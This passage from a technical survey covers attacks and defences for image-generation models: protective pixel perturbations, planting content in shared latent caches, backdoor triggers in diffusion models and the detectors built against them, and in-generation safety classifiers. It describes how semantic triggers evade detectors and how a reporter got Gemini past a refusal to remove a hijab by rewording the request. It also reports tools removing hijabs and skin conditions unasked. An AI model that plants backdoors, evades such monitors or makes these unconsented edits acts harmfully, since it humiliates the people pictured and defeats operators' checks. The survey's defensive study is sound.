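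A third defence, from December 2025, interferes with how the editor connects words to places. If the instruction is to turn the grass purple, cross-attention should be strong between "purple" or "grass" and the lawn. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Attention Guided Defense Against Malicious Edits*, try to reverse this. Their program, DANP, first divides the picture into regions that matter for the instruction and regions that don't. It then changes the pixels to minimize

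(sum of squared attention on relevant regions) − (sum of squared attention elsewhere)

If a photograph has two relevant regions with attention values of 0.9 and 0.7, and two others with values of 0.2 and 0.1, the result is (0.81 + 0.49) − (0.04 + 0.01) = 1.25. If changes to the photograph turn these values into 0.3, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6, the result falls to 0.13 − 1.00 = −0.87, and the edit mostly affects the wrong regions. DANP also pushes the model's noise estimate away from the estimate for the original photograph.

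In one test, a request for purple grass turned the whole picture purple. In another, a request for storm clouds turned the sea into a field and removed a boat.

The team compared edits of 200 protected photographs with edits of the originals. They used LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, which is 0 for identical pictures. Each photograph had one editing instruction that was available to DANP in advance and five that were not.

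| Editor | Known instruction, best rival | Known instruction, DANP | New instructions, best rival | New instructions, DANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.4791 | 0.4861 | 0.4496 | 0.4651 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.5817 | 0.6215 | 0.5316 | 0.5493 |
| HQ-Edit | 0.6963 | 0.7165 | 0.6705 | 0.6849 |

DANP ranked first in every comparison, but mostly by small margins. Nearly all of its effect came from the attention part, which scored 0.4817 on its own when tested on InstructPix2Pix with a known instruction. All three editors are older designs than Flux-Kontext.

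The changes may also be more visible than the paper suggests. By the same LPIPS measure, the protected photographs differed from the originals by 0.27 on InstructPix2Pix, the most of any method compared. For an edited picture, a high score means only that the edit came out differently, so an equally humiliating picture that looks different would count as a success. The FID in He and colleagues' tests has the same flaw, but DeContext's face score at least measures something that the person in the photograph cares about.

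### Which checks could notice

All three methods leave the prompt alone, so a text filter can't notice them.

A classifier that checks the uploaded picture may not do much better. The changes are small and chosen for their effect on the editor, so a classifier with a different network may classify the picture as an ordinary portrait. None of the three papers tested this, and some classifiers might happen to be sensitive to the changes.

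A joint check on the picture and the prompt, like OpenAI's, may not help when someone has altered the pixels to steer the editor. The photograph and the request would both look normal, and the checker would have to predict how the editor will respond to them, which depends on the details of the editor's own network.

A check inside the editor could look for that reaction directly. For example, an operator could record r, the share of attention that goes to the source, and investigate requests where it is unusually high or low. This is only a possibility, because the DeContext paper uses r to protect pictures, not to detect attacks. Its failed cases also suggest that a fixed threshold would flag many innocent requests, since r is already low when a user asks for a completely new scene.

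A check on the finished picture doesn't need to know any of this, because it judges only the result.

An operator can also clean every uploaded picture by adding noise, cropping it or compressing it as a JPEG, to try to destroy any hidden changes. He et al. tested all three methods on their own protective changes and found that cleaning weakened the protection but did not remove it. In one test on pictures of animals and objects, the FID after cleaning was 123, compared with 52 for the control. This gap of 71 points was about 60 percent of the gap without cleaning. With an older protective method, EncoderAttack, the gap after cleaning was only 31 points.

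These figures may understate how well cleaning works against attackers. A protective change succeeds if the edit goes wrong in any way, while an attacker usually wants a particular result, which cleaning might disrupt more easily. Nobody appears to have measured this for the editors discussed here. Besides reducing image quality, cleaning weakens the protection that people add to their own photographs. An operator can't remove attackers' changes and keep protective ones without being able to tell them apart.

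### Latents left over from earlier requests

A latent stored from someone else's earlier request can also change the picture without changing the prompt. Reusing such latents is called approximate caching. *Approximate Caching for Efficiently Serving Diffusion Models* (Agarwal, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) describes NIRVANA, a system of this kind that Adobe developed. On two sets of real requests, it reduced GPU computing by 21 percent, cost by 19 percent and users' waiting time by about 20 percent.

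When a prompt arrives, the service computes its CLIP embedding and compares it with those of stored prompts. If the cosine similarity to the closest one is above a threshold, such as 0.65, the service loads that prompt's latent and continues from there with the new prompt. In the earlier toy example, the two bicycle prompts scored 0.96 and could share a latent, but the bicycle and soup prompts scored 0.48, which is too low. The more similar the prompts, the more steps the service skips, up to about half (15 of 30, for example). If no stored prompt is similar enough, the service generates the picture from scratch and stores its latents for later.

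The early steps settle a picture's layout, so reusing them saves work without spoiling the result. For the same reason, content planted in a stored latent can show up in someone else's picture. *Attacks on Approximate Caches in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, by Sun, Jie and Liu of the University of Waterloo, also found that a shared cache can leak information between users.

The paper proposes three defences but gives no measurements for them. The first is to choose at random among several similar entries instead of always taking the closest. If one of five suitable entries contains planted content and would otherwise be the closest match, the chance of using it falls from 100 to 20 percent. However, the starting point is less similar on average, so the service can skip fewer steps. An attacker who plants several entries would regain some of the advantage.

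The second defence is a content filter for the cache, for instance one that checks pictures for logos and prompts for descriptions of logos. The text check can help here because the stored prompt that introduced the logo probably mentions it, even though the later user's prompt does not. Mistakes also do less harm than in an ordinary prompt filter. If the filter wrongly flags a prompt, the service can still make the picture without storing the latents, so the user notices nothing and the only loss is some computing time later. An operator could therefore make this filter much stricter than one that refuses requests.

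The third proposal is to monitor accounts. Exploring a cache takes many prompts, so a service could slow down or block users who send unusually many. This would make attacks harder to prepare but would not remove anything already in the cache.

Separate caches for each user would prevent one person's latents from reaching another. The service would still save computing when the same person sent similar prompts, as people do when they refine a picture, but not when different users did.

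### Edits that nobody requested

Unlike a planted logo, which is visible to anyone who looks for it, other unwanted changes are hard to recognize without the original picture. Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) reports that Rhiannon Morgan, who has a rare skin condition, discovered that AI editing had smoothed away its signs in a workplace photograph. Tests by BBC Wales found that several AI tools removed visible differences from pictures. Dawn's *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* describes tests in which image tools removed a woman's hijab, although the users had not asked for this.

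A filter for harmful content would pass all of these results, since each shows an ordinary person. But a program could compare the picture before and after the edit and check the changes against the instruction. This would catch mistakes such as removing a headscarf when the user asked for better lighting, but it can't help when the user asked for the headscarf to be removed.

### Consent does not show in the picture

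On October 1, 2026, the Guardian published a test of that case. According to SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026), a reporter gave four AI assistants a picture of a woman in a hijab and asked them to remove it. ChatGPT and Grok removed the hijab. Gemini at first refused to remove clothing or head coverings without the person's consent, but complied after the reporter reworded the request. Claude has no image generation or editing tools, but it said that it would have declined anyway.

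ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit. But both ChatGPT and Grok refused when the reporter asked them to remove the woman's dress. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) reports the same contrast. ChatGPT's explanation was that removing a hijab changes a head covering, while removing a dress exposes the body.

The test was small and used an AI-generated picture of a woman, so it doesn't show how often the assistants would comply or whether they would treat a photograph of a real person differently. But it does show which harms these safeguards cover. A filter can enforce a rule against nudity by checking the edited image. The rule also blocks many edits that the person pictured would never have agreed to, even though the system has no information about whether they agreed. It doesn't block the removal of a hijab, because the result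 is a portrait of a woman with uncovered hair.

Suppose a woman uploads her own portrait and asks for the headscarf to be removed so she can see how a haircut would look. A stranger who wants to humiliate her uploads the same portrait with the same request. The prompt, the uploaded picture and the result are identical, so any check that uses only those three must treat both people alike. The operator can refuse both requests, as Gemini did at first, or allow both.

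The operator needs information from outside the picture to tell them apart, and sometimes has it. In November 2026, Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI, the company behind Grok, and X, the company behind the social network Grok runs on. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) summarizes her complaint, and Estadão's *Muçulmana processa X por montagens do Grok que removem hijab* also covers the case. She alleges that several accounts replied to a photograph she had posted of herself and asked Grok for sexualized versions, and that Grok posted them, including one without her hijab. The allegations are unproven.

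If events went as she describes, nothing in the pixels indicated whether there was consent, but the network's records showed that the requests came from accounts other than the one that had posted the photograph. A service could refuse to alter people's appearance in such cases, or ask the owner of the photograph first. Someone could still save the picture and upload it to another service, which would have no record of where it came from.

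## Backdoored models and the search for triggers in attention patterns

Attackers can alter a model's inputs through uploaded pictures and stored latents, but they can also change the model itself and wait for other people to download it. Training an image generator from scratch is expensive, so many companies and hobbyists start from a model or adaptor that someone else has posted online. That person may have built in a backdoor, which stays inactive until a prompt contains the trigger.

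### Where a backdoor can be

The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a sentence structure, or a letter from another alphabet that looks like a familiar one. In some backdoors, the attacker has retrained the text encoder so that a prompt with the trigger gets nearly the same embedding as a prompt of the attacker's choice, while other prompts keep their old embeddings. The image network works normally but receives the wrong description.

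Other backdoors leave the text encoder intact and change the cross-attention weights, so that the trigger gets the keys and values of another concept. A backdoor can also come from poisoned training data or be distributed in a LoRA adapter.

The attacker may type the trigger to get forbidden pictures from a service that runs the model. An ordinary user may also type it unknowingly if it is a common phrase. *UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that shows children inappropriate pictures.

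### Pictures that are wrong but break no rule

A prompt with a trigger can read like any other, so a prompt filter has little to detect, except perhaps when it uses the embedding from an altered text encoder, as described earlier. An image checker can still catch nudity or gore. But backdoors can also control objects, visual attributes and artistic styles, according to *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). A backdoor might put one company's logo on every coffee cup, imitate one artist's style, or draw every doctor as a man. None of these belongs to a forbidden category, and an operator could hardly forbid them, since users may legitimately ask for a male doctor, for example. Comparing the picture with the prompt doesn't help much either, because a picture of a male doctor matches the prompt "a doctor". The audits of adaptors described earlier look for signs of forbidden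 material, so they aren't designed to flag these changes.

Backdoor detectors therefore look for the trigger's effect on the model instead of checking what the picture shows. A trigger has to override the rest of the prompt to put its own content in the picture, and this may leave traces in the attention weights.

### T2IShield looks for words with the same attention map

For each word in a prompt, the attention weights form a map that shows how much each region of the picture draws on that word. With a harmless prompt, the map for "dog" has high weights where the dog is, and the map for "sky" has high weights at the top. In *T2IShield*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that a trigger makes the maps of the other words resemble its own. They call this the assimilation phenomenon and use two tests to detect it.

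The first test averages each word's map over all 50 denoising steps, then measures how far the maps are from their common average:

F = (1/L) Σᵢ |Mᵢ − M̄|

Here L is the number of tokens, Mᵢ is the map of token i, M̄ is the average map, and |…| is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. A low F means the maps are alike, and T2IShield flags the prompt if F is below 2.5.

In a toy example with a four-region picture and a four-word prompt, each region has one attention weight per word, and these four weights add up to 1.

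| Word | Weights in the four regions, harmless prompt | Weights in the four regions, prompt with a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Second | 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Third | 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Fourth (the trigger, in the last column) | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 |

The average map is 0.25 everywhere in both cases. Each map of the harmless prompt is √(0.45² + 3 × 0.15²) = 0.52 away from it, so F is 0.52. With the trigger, the distances are 0.1 for the three ordinary words and 0.3 for the trigger, so F falls to 0.15. (The real threshold is higher because real maps have far more regions.)

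But suppose the trigger dominates even more, with weights of 0.7 everywhere, and the other words get 0.1. The maps are still flat, but they now differ enough in strength to raise F to 0.45, almost the value for the harmless prompt. Wang and colleagues saw something similar with Villan Diffusion, one of the two backdoors they tested, which changed the shape of the maps but left differences in strength.

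Their second test uses covariance, which measures whether the weights in two regions rise and fall together from word to word. In the harmless prompt, a word with a high weight in the first region has a low weight in the second, and the covariance is −0.03. With the strongly dominating trigger, each word has the same weight in both regions, and the covariance is +0.09. T2IShield computes such covariances from compressed versions of the maps and passes them to a simple classifier trained on 3,000 harmless prompts and 3,000 with triggers.

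Wang and colleagues tested both methods on triggers that they had not used in training. The other backdoor, Rickrolling, changes the text encoder.

| Backdoor | Test | Triggered prompts flagged | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Norm | 97.8% | 92.5% |
| Rickrolling | Covariance | 85.8% | 96.6% |
| Villan Diffusion | Norm | 95.8% | 66.1% |
| Villan Diffusion | Covariance | 95.0% | 80.2% |

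If half of the prompts in each test were harmless, the norm test wrongly flagged about half of the harmless prompts on the Villan models, and the covariance test wrongly flagged nearly a quarter.

The calculations take only about 10 milliseconds, but the service has to run all the denoising steps first. For flagged prompts, T2IShield can then search for the trigger. It cuts the prompt in half, makes a picture from each half, keeps the half that reproduces the original picture, and repeats this until one token is left. The search takes about 39 seconds. If neither half reproduces the picture, T2IShield treats the flag as a false alarm. Once the trigger was found, editing the text encoder to remove the trigger's meaning lowered the attack success rate from 97 to 1 percent.

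### UFID compares several pictures

UFID needs no access to the model's internals. It adds unrelated phrases to the prompt, generates a picture for each version, and uses CLIP or another image encoder to measure how similar the pictures are. Adding "kitchen dish washer" to an ordinary prompt should change the picture considerably. If the prompt contains a trigger, the backdoor still produces its target content, so the pictures stay alike. UFID flags the prompt if the similarity between the pictures is above a threshold.

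Guan and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.89 on text-to-image models, ranging from 0.81 to 0.96 depending on the backdoor. The method is slow because every extra version requires generating another picture. In a later test by the T2IShield team, one check took 47 seconds with 15 pictures per prompt. Guan and colleagues found that about four versions balanced speed and accuracy well.

UFID depends on the pictures that a backdoor forces being alike, so it may miss a backdoor that adds a small logo to otherwise varied pictures. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that UFID does less well when the forced pictures are as varied as normal ones, and suggest that a defender could add other information to the comparison. They also tested an attacker who mixed ordinary pictures into the backdoor's target. Detection became worse, but the backdoor also stopped producing the intended picture. That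 test used a small model that makes pictures without prompts, so it is weak evidence about text-to-image systems.

### Following attention and neuron activity over time

The T2IShield team later found that newer backdoors did not leave the pattern their first method was designed to detect. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead tracks how attention maps change from one denoising step to the next.

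They concentrate on the marker that ends the text, whose embedding summarizes the prompt. With a harmless prompt, attention soon moves from this marker to the important words, so its map changes faster than the others. With a trigger, its map changes more slowly. The simpler version of the method computes

score = Σₜ (change in the end marker's map − average change in the other maps)

over a few early steps and flags the prompt if the score is at most 0.00048. If the end marker's map changes by 0.012 in total and the others by 0.010 on average, the score is 0.002 and the prompt passes. If the end marker's map changes by only 0.007, the score is −0.003 and the program flags the prompt. A second version also models how the maps influence one another.

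The method needs only five or six denoising steps, so it took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds per prompt, compared with 3.2 seconds for T2IShield. Over five backdoors, the second version had an average AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.800 for T2IShield's better test. The second version did poorly on BadT2I, which works through poisoned training data, with an AUROC of 0.613.

Wang and colleagues also built a backdoor designed to leave the end marker alone. Against it, the AUROC of the detector's second version fell only from 0.860 to 0.828, while the backdoor's own success rate fell from 80 to 56 percent. They take this as a sign that it is hard to evade the detector without weakening the attack. But they tested only one such backdoor, and a more determined attacker might find a better balance between evasion and success rate.

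NaviT2I uses the activity of the network's neurons instead of its attention maps. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (Zhai et al., 2025) reports that trigger tokens change this activity strongly in the early steps of generation. NaviT2I masks one token at a time and scores it by how much the activity changes, adjusted for how much the masking changes the prompt's meaning. Masking "dog" changes both a lot. Masking a meaningless character should change neither, so a large change in activity is suspicious. NaviT2I flags the prompt if one token's score stands out from the rest. The paper also reports that the method works on newer transformer-based generators and remains effective against attackers who adapt to it.

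In *Fine-Grained Prompt Screening*, Xu and colleagues (2025) also check one word at a time, but they measure each word's effect on the words that name objects. This lets them detect and locate a trigger in one operation.

### Scaling the attention to expose a trigger

The methods so far observe the model as it normally runs or change the prompt. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, from April 2026, changes the attention itself and measures how the model responds. The method, SET, multiplies all the attention scores by a factor λ before the softmax:

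R(λ) = softmax(λS) V

S contains the scores, V contains the tokens' values, and R is the output passed to the rest of the network. A factor λ below 1 makes the weights more equal, and a factor above 1 concentrates them on the token with the highest score. SET records the mean squared difference between R(λ) and the normal output R(1).

Suppose a region draws on two tokens whose values are 1 and 0, so its output equals the first token's weight. The scores are 1 and 0 in a balanced case, and 5 and 0 in a dominated case.

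| Case | Normal output | Output at λ = 0.2 | Squared difference | Output at λ = 7 | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.731 | 0.550 | 0.033 | 0.999 | 0.072 |
| Dominated | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.069 | 1.000 | 0.00004 |

The dominated region reacts more when the program weakens the attention and hardly reacts when the program strengthens it, because the first token already has almost all the weight. Using only one factor would make the two cases harder to distinguish.

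Li, Li and colleagues give a partial explanation of why this works. For factors close to 1, they prove that the average squared difference is approximately Γ(λ − 1)², where Γ depends on the kind of input. For one region and two tokens,

Γ = [p₁ p₂ (a − b)(v₁ − v₂)]²

where p₁ and p₂ are the normal weights, a and b the scores, and v₁ and v₂ the values. This gives 0.039 in the balanced case and 0.001 in the dominated one. If harmless and triggered prompts have different values of Γ, their average responses must separate. The proof assumes that the values differ and does not show that a backdoor makes them differ. It also applies only near λ = 1, while SET uses factors from 0.2 to 20, as the team acknowledges. The case for the method therefore depends on its test results.

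The full procedure has three stages. First, the program runs the first five denoising steps normally, then repeats them with cross-attention scaled by factors of 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20 in turn. It also scales self-attention, so that the disturbance spreads further through the picture, but measures only the cross-attention outputs. Each combination of factor, step and network layer gives one number, and together these numbers form a profile of the prompt.

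In the second stage, the program collects the profiles of 1,000 harmless prompts. A small network compresses each profile into an embedding z, and training draws these embeddings towards a center c. It also finds a radius r by minimizing

r² + (1/(νN)) Σ max(0, |z − c|² − r²)

where N is the number of prompts. A larger radius increases the first term, and prompts left outside it increase the second. The setting ν controls what share of harmless prompts may fall outside.

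Finally, the program computes each new prompt's embedding and flags the prompt if the embedding lies outside the radius. Training requires no examples of triggers.

The team tested five backdoors on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using COCO captions and adding triggers to half of them. Besides Rickrolling, Villan Diffusion and BadT2I, they tested EvilEdit, which changes the cross-attention weights directly, and IBA, which uses sentence structure as its trigger and is trained to leave few traces. The table shows the AUROC for each backdoor and the average share of correct verdicts.

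| Detector | Rickrolling | Villan | BadT2I | EvilEdit | IBA | Average | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, norm | 0.999 | 0.733 | 0.723 | 0.363 | 0.409 | 0.645 | 60.0% |
| T2IShield, covariance | 0.999 | 0.961 | 0.998 | 0.450 | 0.055 | 0.693 | 76.2% |
| Dynamic Attention Analysis, first version | 0.840 | 0.748 | 0.876 | 0.791 | 0.721 | 0.795 | 74.8% |
| Dynamic Attention Analysis, second version | 0.960 | 0.820 | 0.973 | 0.766 | 0.783 | 0.860 | 78.3% |
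| NaviT2I | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.708 | 0.549 | 0.850 | 77.6% |
| UFID | 0.374 | 0.999 | 0.287 | 0.490 | 0.137 | 0.457 | 60.4% |
| SET | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.834 | 0.929 | 0.951 | 84.8% |

Several detectors do about as well as SET on the backdoors with obvious triggers. Its advantage is mostly on EvilEdit and IBA.

The covariance test has an AUROC of 0.055 on IBA, so reversing its verdicts would give 0.945. The test responds to this backdoor, but in the opposite direction from the one its designers expected, perhaps because IBA's training against such traces made the maps more varied than normal. Li, Li and colleagues also found that the direction of the response to scaling depends on the backdoor. SET avoids this problem because it flags any departure from normal, whatever the direction.

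Despite its high AUROC on IBA, SET correctly classified only 64.9 percent of those prompts, and 65.1 percent for EvilEdit, where guessing would be right half the time in both cases. SET usually ranks triggered prompts as more suspicious than harmless ones, but the learned radius is a poor cutoff for these two backdoors. If all the errors on IBA were misses, SET would have missed 70 percent of the triggered prompts. A better radius would help, but a defender without examples of the backdoor has no obvious way to find it.

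Li, Li and colleagues do not report a running time for SET. If each factor needs its own run, the check takes 30 denoising steps. The service can reuse five of them if the prompt passes. On the hardware that took 3.2 seconds to generate a picture in 50 steps, 30 steps would take about 1.9 seconds. That would make SET faster than T2IShield or UFID but about five times as slow as Dynamic Attention Analysis. Preparing the 1,000 harmless profiles would take about half an hour for each model.

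### How far the scores can be trusted

SET is very sensitive to its settings. Its average AUROC was 0.951 with 1,000 harmless training prompts, but 0.618 with 800, 0.445 with 1,200 and 0.701 with 1,500. Without the scaling of self-attention, the average was 0.338. Li, Li and colleagues explain that too few prompts describe normal behavior poorly and too many make the normal region too large. This would account for a gradual decline on either side of 1,000, but not for a drop below chance at 1,200 followed by a recovery at 1,500. The team may have found settings that happen to suit these five backdoors. A defender facing an unknown backdoor could not tune the settings in this way.

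Different teams have also reported very different AUROCs for the same detector and type of backdoor. The last column comes from *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, September 2026).

| Detector and backdoor | Wang and colleagues (2025) | Li, Li and colleagues | Li, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| UFID, Rickrolling | 0.983 | 0.374 | 0.617 |
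| UFID, BadT2I | 0.701 | 0.287 | 0.714 |
| T2IShield (norm), IBA | 0.941 | 0.409 | not tested |
| T2IShield (covariance), BadT2I | 0.503 | 0.998 | not reported separately |
| Dynamic Attention Analysis (second version), BadT2I | 0.613 | 0.973 | not tested |
| NaviT2I, EvilEdit | not tested | 0.708 | 0.955 |

Each team trained its own backdoored models, with different triggers, prompts and versions of Stable Diffusion. Wang and colleagues also removed triggered prompts that failed to produce the attacker's content. These choices seem to affect the scores at least as much as the choice of detector, so a lead of a few points in one paper means little. In all three papers, the team's own method has the best average of the detectors compared.

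### Learning how denoising normally proceeds

Li, Liu and colleagues also train their detector, NDDL, only on harmless prompts. At each step, it records summaries of the attention, the latent and the estimated noise, such as how concentrated the attention is and how much the latent has changed. A small network learns to predict the next step's summaries from the current ones. When a backdoor pushes the picture in an unusual direction, the prediction error rises. NDDL averages the error over windows of five steps and flags the prompt if the largest average is too high. The windows are short because averaging over the whole run could hide a brief disturbance.

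On Stable Diffusion 1.5, NDDL correctly classified 96.8 to 99 percent of prompts across five backdoors. Detection required combining different kinds of summary. On BadT2I, the attention, latent and noise summaries each had an AUROC of about 0.6 alone, but all three together reached 0.992. On two transformer-based generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and PixArt-α, NDDL correctly classified 91 to 92 percent of prompts. The signal was clearest in the middle of the denoising process, so NDDL needs generation to run longer than the detectors that use only the first few steps.

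NDDL locates a trigger by replacing each word in turn with words that carry little meaning, such as "the" or "some", and checking whether the prediction error falls. It identified the whole trigger in 98.8 percent of prompts with a single-token trigger and 89.2 percent of those with a trigger sentence.

The comparison does not include SET. The closest competing detector, STEDF, was slightly better on BadT2I but clearly worse on one newer backdoor.

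### When the trigger is a whole meaning

In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that the detection rates of T2IShield, UFID and NaviT2I fell to between 2 and 25.8 percent when the trigger was a meaning that many sentences could express.

This result fits the way these detectors work. T2IShield relies on one token imposing its attention pattern on the rest, and NaviT2I relies on one token standing out when the program masks it. If every word contributes a little, none of them looks unusual.

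The newer methods aren't designed to look for a particular word. SET measures the response of the whole prompt, and its results on IBA, where the trigger is a sentence structure, give some support to this approach. Li, Liu and colleagues argue that learning normal denoising makes a detector less dependent on how a backdoor works. But neither team tested a backdoor triggered by meaning. NDDL also finds the trigger by replacing one word at a time, so this step might fail on such a backdoor even if detection worked.

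### What a defender needs

UFID is the only detector here that someone could use on a model run by another company. The others need access to the attention weights or other internal values. A company that has downloaded a model has this access, but customers of a closed service don't. Guan and colleagues accept somewhat lower accuracy so that UFID can work without it.

Every method also needs example prompts. T2IShield used harmless prompts and prompts containing known triggers to train its classifier, and Dynamic Attention Analysis used both kinds to set its thresholds. UFID, NaviT2I, SET and NDDL need only harmless prompts, which are easy to collect but should resemble the service's real traffic. SET was trained and tested on COCO captions, so the earlier doubts about those captions apply here too.

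SET and NDDL learn what is normal by running harmless examples through the suspicious model itself. If the attacker chose a common word as the trigger, some of these supposedly harmless examples may contain it, and the detector may learn the backdoor's effect as normal. A model that adds a bias to every picture has no trigger, so these methods would have no unaffected examples for comparison.

Triggers are probably even rarer than harmful requests, so most flags would be false alarms. If one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger, a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless prompts would raise about 100 false alarms for each trigger it found. Refusing every flagged prompt would annoy users for little benefit.

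Instead of refusing flagged prompts, a service could slightly reword them. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2024) showed that small changes, such as a synonym, a translated word or a misspelling, often keep a trigger from working while preserving the prompt's meaning. A service could also reword every prompt without using a detector, though this would reduce accuracy somewhat. Rewording would probably not stop a backdoor triggered by a prompt's meaning, since it preserves that meaning.

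The operator could also collect flagged prompts and search them for triggers in the background, where 39 seconds per prompt matters less. Unlike a content filter, which has to judge every request correctly, a backdoor detector can miss many triggered prompts and still be useful, because one confirmed trigger is reason enough to stop using the model.

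## FlowGuard, InGuard and other detectors that check during generation

Backdoor detectors such as SET and NDDL examine the generator's internal values for signs of a trigger. These values also carry information about what the picture will show. Since 2025, several teams have used them to detect unsafe content while the picture is forming, so that the operator can stop generation. Most of these newer detectors check the forming picture as well as the prompt, so they might also catch attacks that use a harmless prompt.

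### Why a half-made picture reveals its content

The first denoising step can determine some of what appears in the finished picture. In *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, Liu, Zhang and Long (2025) ran the first step with a prompt for a bloody scene and all later steps with a prompt for a dog on grass. The finished picture still contained blood, although the latent after one step looks like pure static to a person.

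A program can bring out this hidden content with the preview formula from the beginning of the report, which estimates the clean latent:

estimated z₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε) / √aₜ

Here ε is the network's estimate of the noise. The network already computes it at every step, so the preview requires only a little extra arithmetic.

Suppose one number in the finished latent should be 1, the noise at that position is 0.5, and the network estimates it as 0.6. When aₜ is 0.64, the noisy latent contains 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, and the preview is (1.1 − 0.6 × 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.925. Much earlier, when aₜ is 0.04, the noisy latent contains 0.2 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.69, and the preview is (0.69 − 0.98 × 0.6) / 0.2 = 0.51. The network's estimate is off by 0.1 in both cases, but the early preview is off by 0.49 and the later one by only 0.075.

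Newer generators such as Qwen-Image and FLUX use flow matching, in which the network estimates a velocity v, the clean latent minus the noise. If the current latent x is t parts picture and 1 − t parts noise, the preview is x + (1 − t) · v. With the same picture value of 1 and noise value of 0.5, the correct velocity is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. At t = 0.4, x is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the preview is 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1. In an example from *InGuard*, a nine-step generator's preview showed a recognizable scene by the third or fourth step, when the latent itself still looked like noise.

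Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, measured how closely such previews resemble the finished picture. On three versions of Stable Diffusion, the cosine similarity between their CLIP embeddings rose steadily, exceeding 0.90 with 15 of 50 steps left and 0.95 with 10 left. A detector can often recognize a nude body or a wound well before then, because it doesn't have to predict the whole picture.

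### What an early stop saves

If a service stops at step 10 of 50, it skips 80 percent of the denoising work. Based on the times that Liu and colleagues published for each part of their system, stopping there cuts the total time by 76 percent, from about 7.9 seconds to about 1.9. The time saving is slightly smaller because preparing the request takes the same time in both cases and the detector takes 0.12 seconds.

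The service saves this time only on the requests it stops. Suppose it receives one million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its detector catches 90 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly stops 5 percent of the rest. Without the detector, the requests would take 50 million steps. Stopping 900 harmful requests saves 36,000 steps, or 0.07 percent. Wrongly stopping nearly 50,000 harmless requests saves another 2 million steps, or 4 percent, but the users who made them don't get their pictures.

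### IGD and Wukong

*Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced In-Generation Detection (IGD), one of the first detectors of this kind. IGD feeds the diffusion model's noise estimate at step 5 of 50 to a small neural network that classifies the request as safe or unsafe. The classifier's training set contained 1,400 prompts from I2P and 1,400 captions from COCO, but no adversarial prompts.

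On Stable Diffusion 1.5, IGD correctly classified 91.0 percent of the prompts in an ordinary test and 93.9 percent in an adversarial one. With the threshold set to catch 95 percent of the harmful prompts, IGD wrongly flagged 26.1 percent of the harmless captions in the ordinary test and 7.4 percent in the adversarial one, compared with 56.9 and 15.1 percent for GuardT2I. IGD was similarly accurate when trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1.

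IGD may not mainly detect unsafe pictures. Its training data labels every I2P prompt harmful, but when Liu and colleagues generated pictures from I2P with SDXL, only 32 percent were unsafe. IGD may therefore have partly learned to distinguish the style of I2P prompts from that of captions, like the embedding detectors trained on similar data. Its accuracy also fell from 91.0 percent at step 5 to 80.8 percent at step 15, then rose to 90.3 percent at step 50. If it relied on the picture's content, its accuracy should have improved as the picture became clearer.

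Liu and colleagues trained their detector, Wukong, on labels for individual pictures. They generated ten pictures with different seeds for each of 7,640 prompts. GPT-4o-mini labeled every picture, and OpenAI's moderation model served as a cross-check. About 90 percent of the prompts produced at least one unsafe picture, but only 54 percent of the pictures were unsafe, so the same prompt could appear in the training data with both labels.

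At step 10 of generation, Wukong takes the image network's features just before the last cross-attention layer. It reuses that layer's weights to score each region of the unfinished image against seven fixed words, such as "sexual" and "violence", instead of the prompt. A small trained network then converts the scores into a probability for each kind of harm.

Wukong's AUROC was 0.955 on new prompts from its own collection and 0.877 on I2P. On three sets of adversarial prompts, it ranged from 0.83 to 0.92, while the best text filter scored between 0.58 and 0.65. Wukong's AUROC was above 0.7 after one step and peaked within the first ten steps.

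### FlowGuard turns every latent into a small picture

IGD and Wukong each depend on the internals of one generator, so an operator who runs several generators must train a separate detector for each one. FlowGuard, which Yang and colleagues published in April 2026, turns the latents of different generators into small pictures that a single classifier can check.

A generator's normal decoder is a large neural network. FlowGuard replaces it with a linear decoder, which computes each color value as a weighted sum of the latent's numbers plus a constant. For example, if one cell of the latent contains (1, 0.5, −1, 0), the weights for red are (0.3, 0.2, −0.1, 0.2) and the constant is 0, the red value is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.5. FlowGuard's largest linear decoder has about 310,000 weights and its smallest has only 12. These decoders produce blurry pictures of 128 by 128 pixels with slightly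 wrong colors, but the contents are recognizable.

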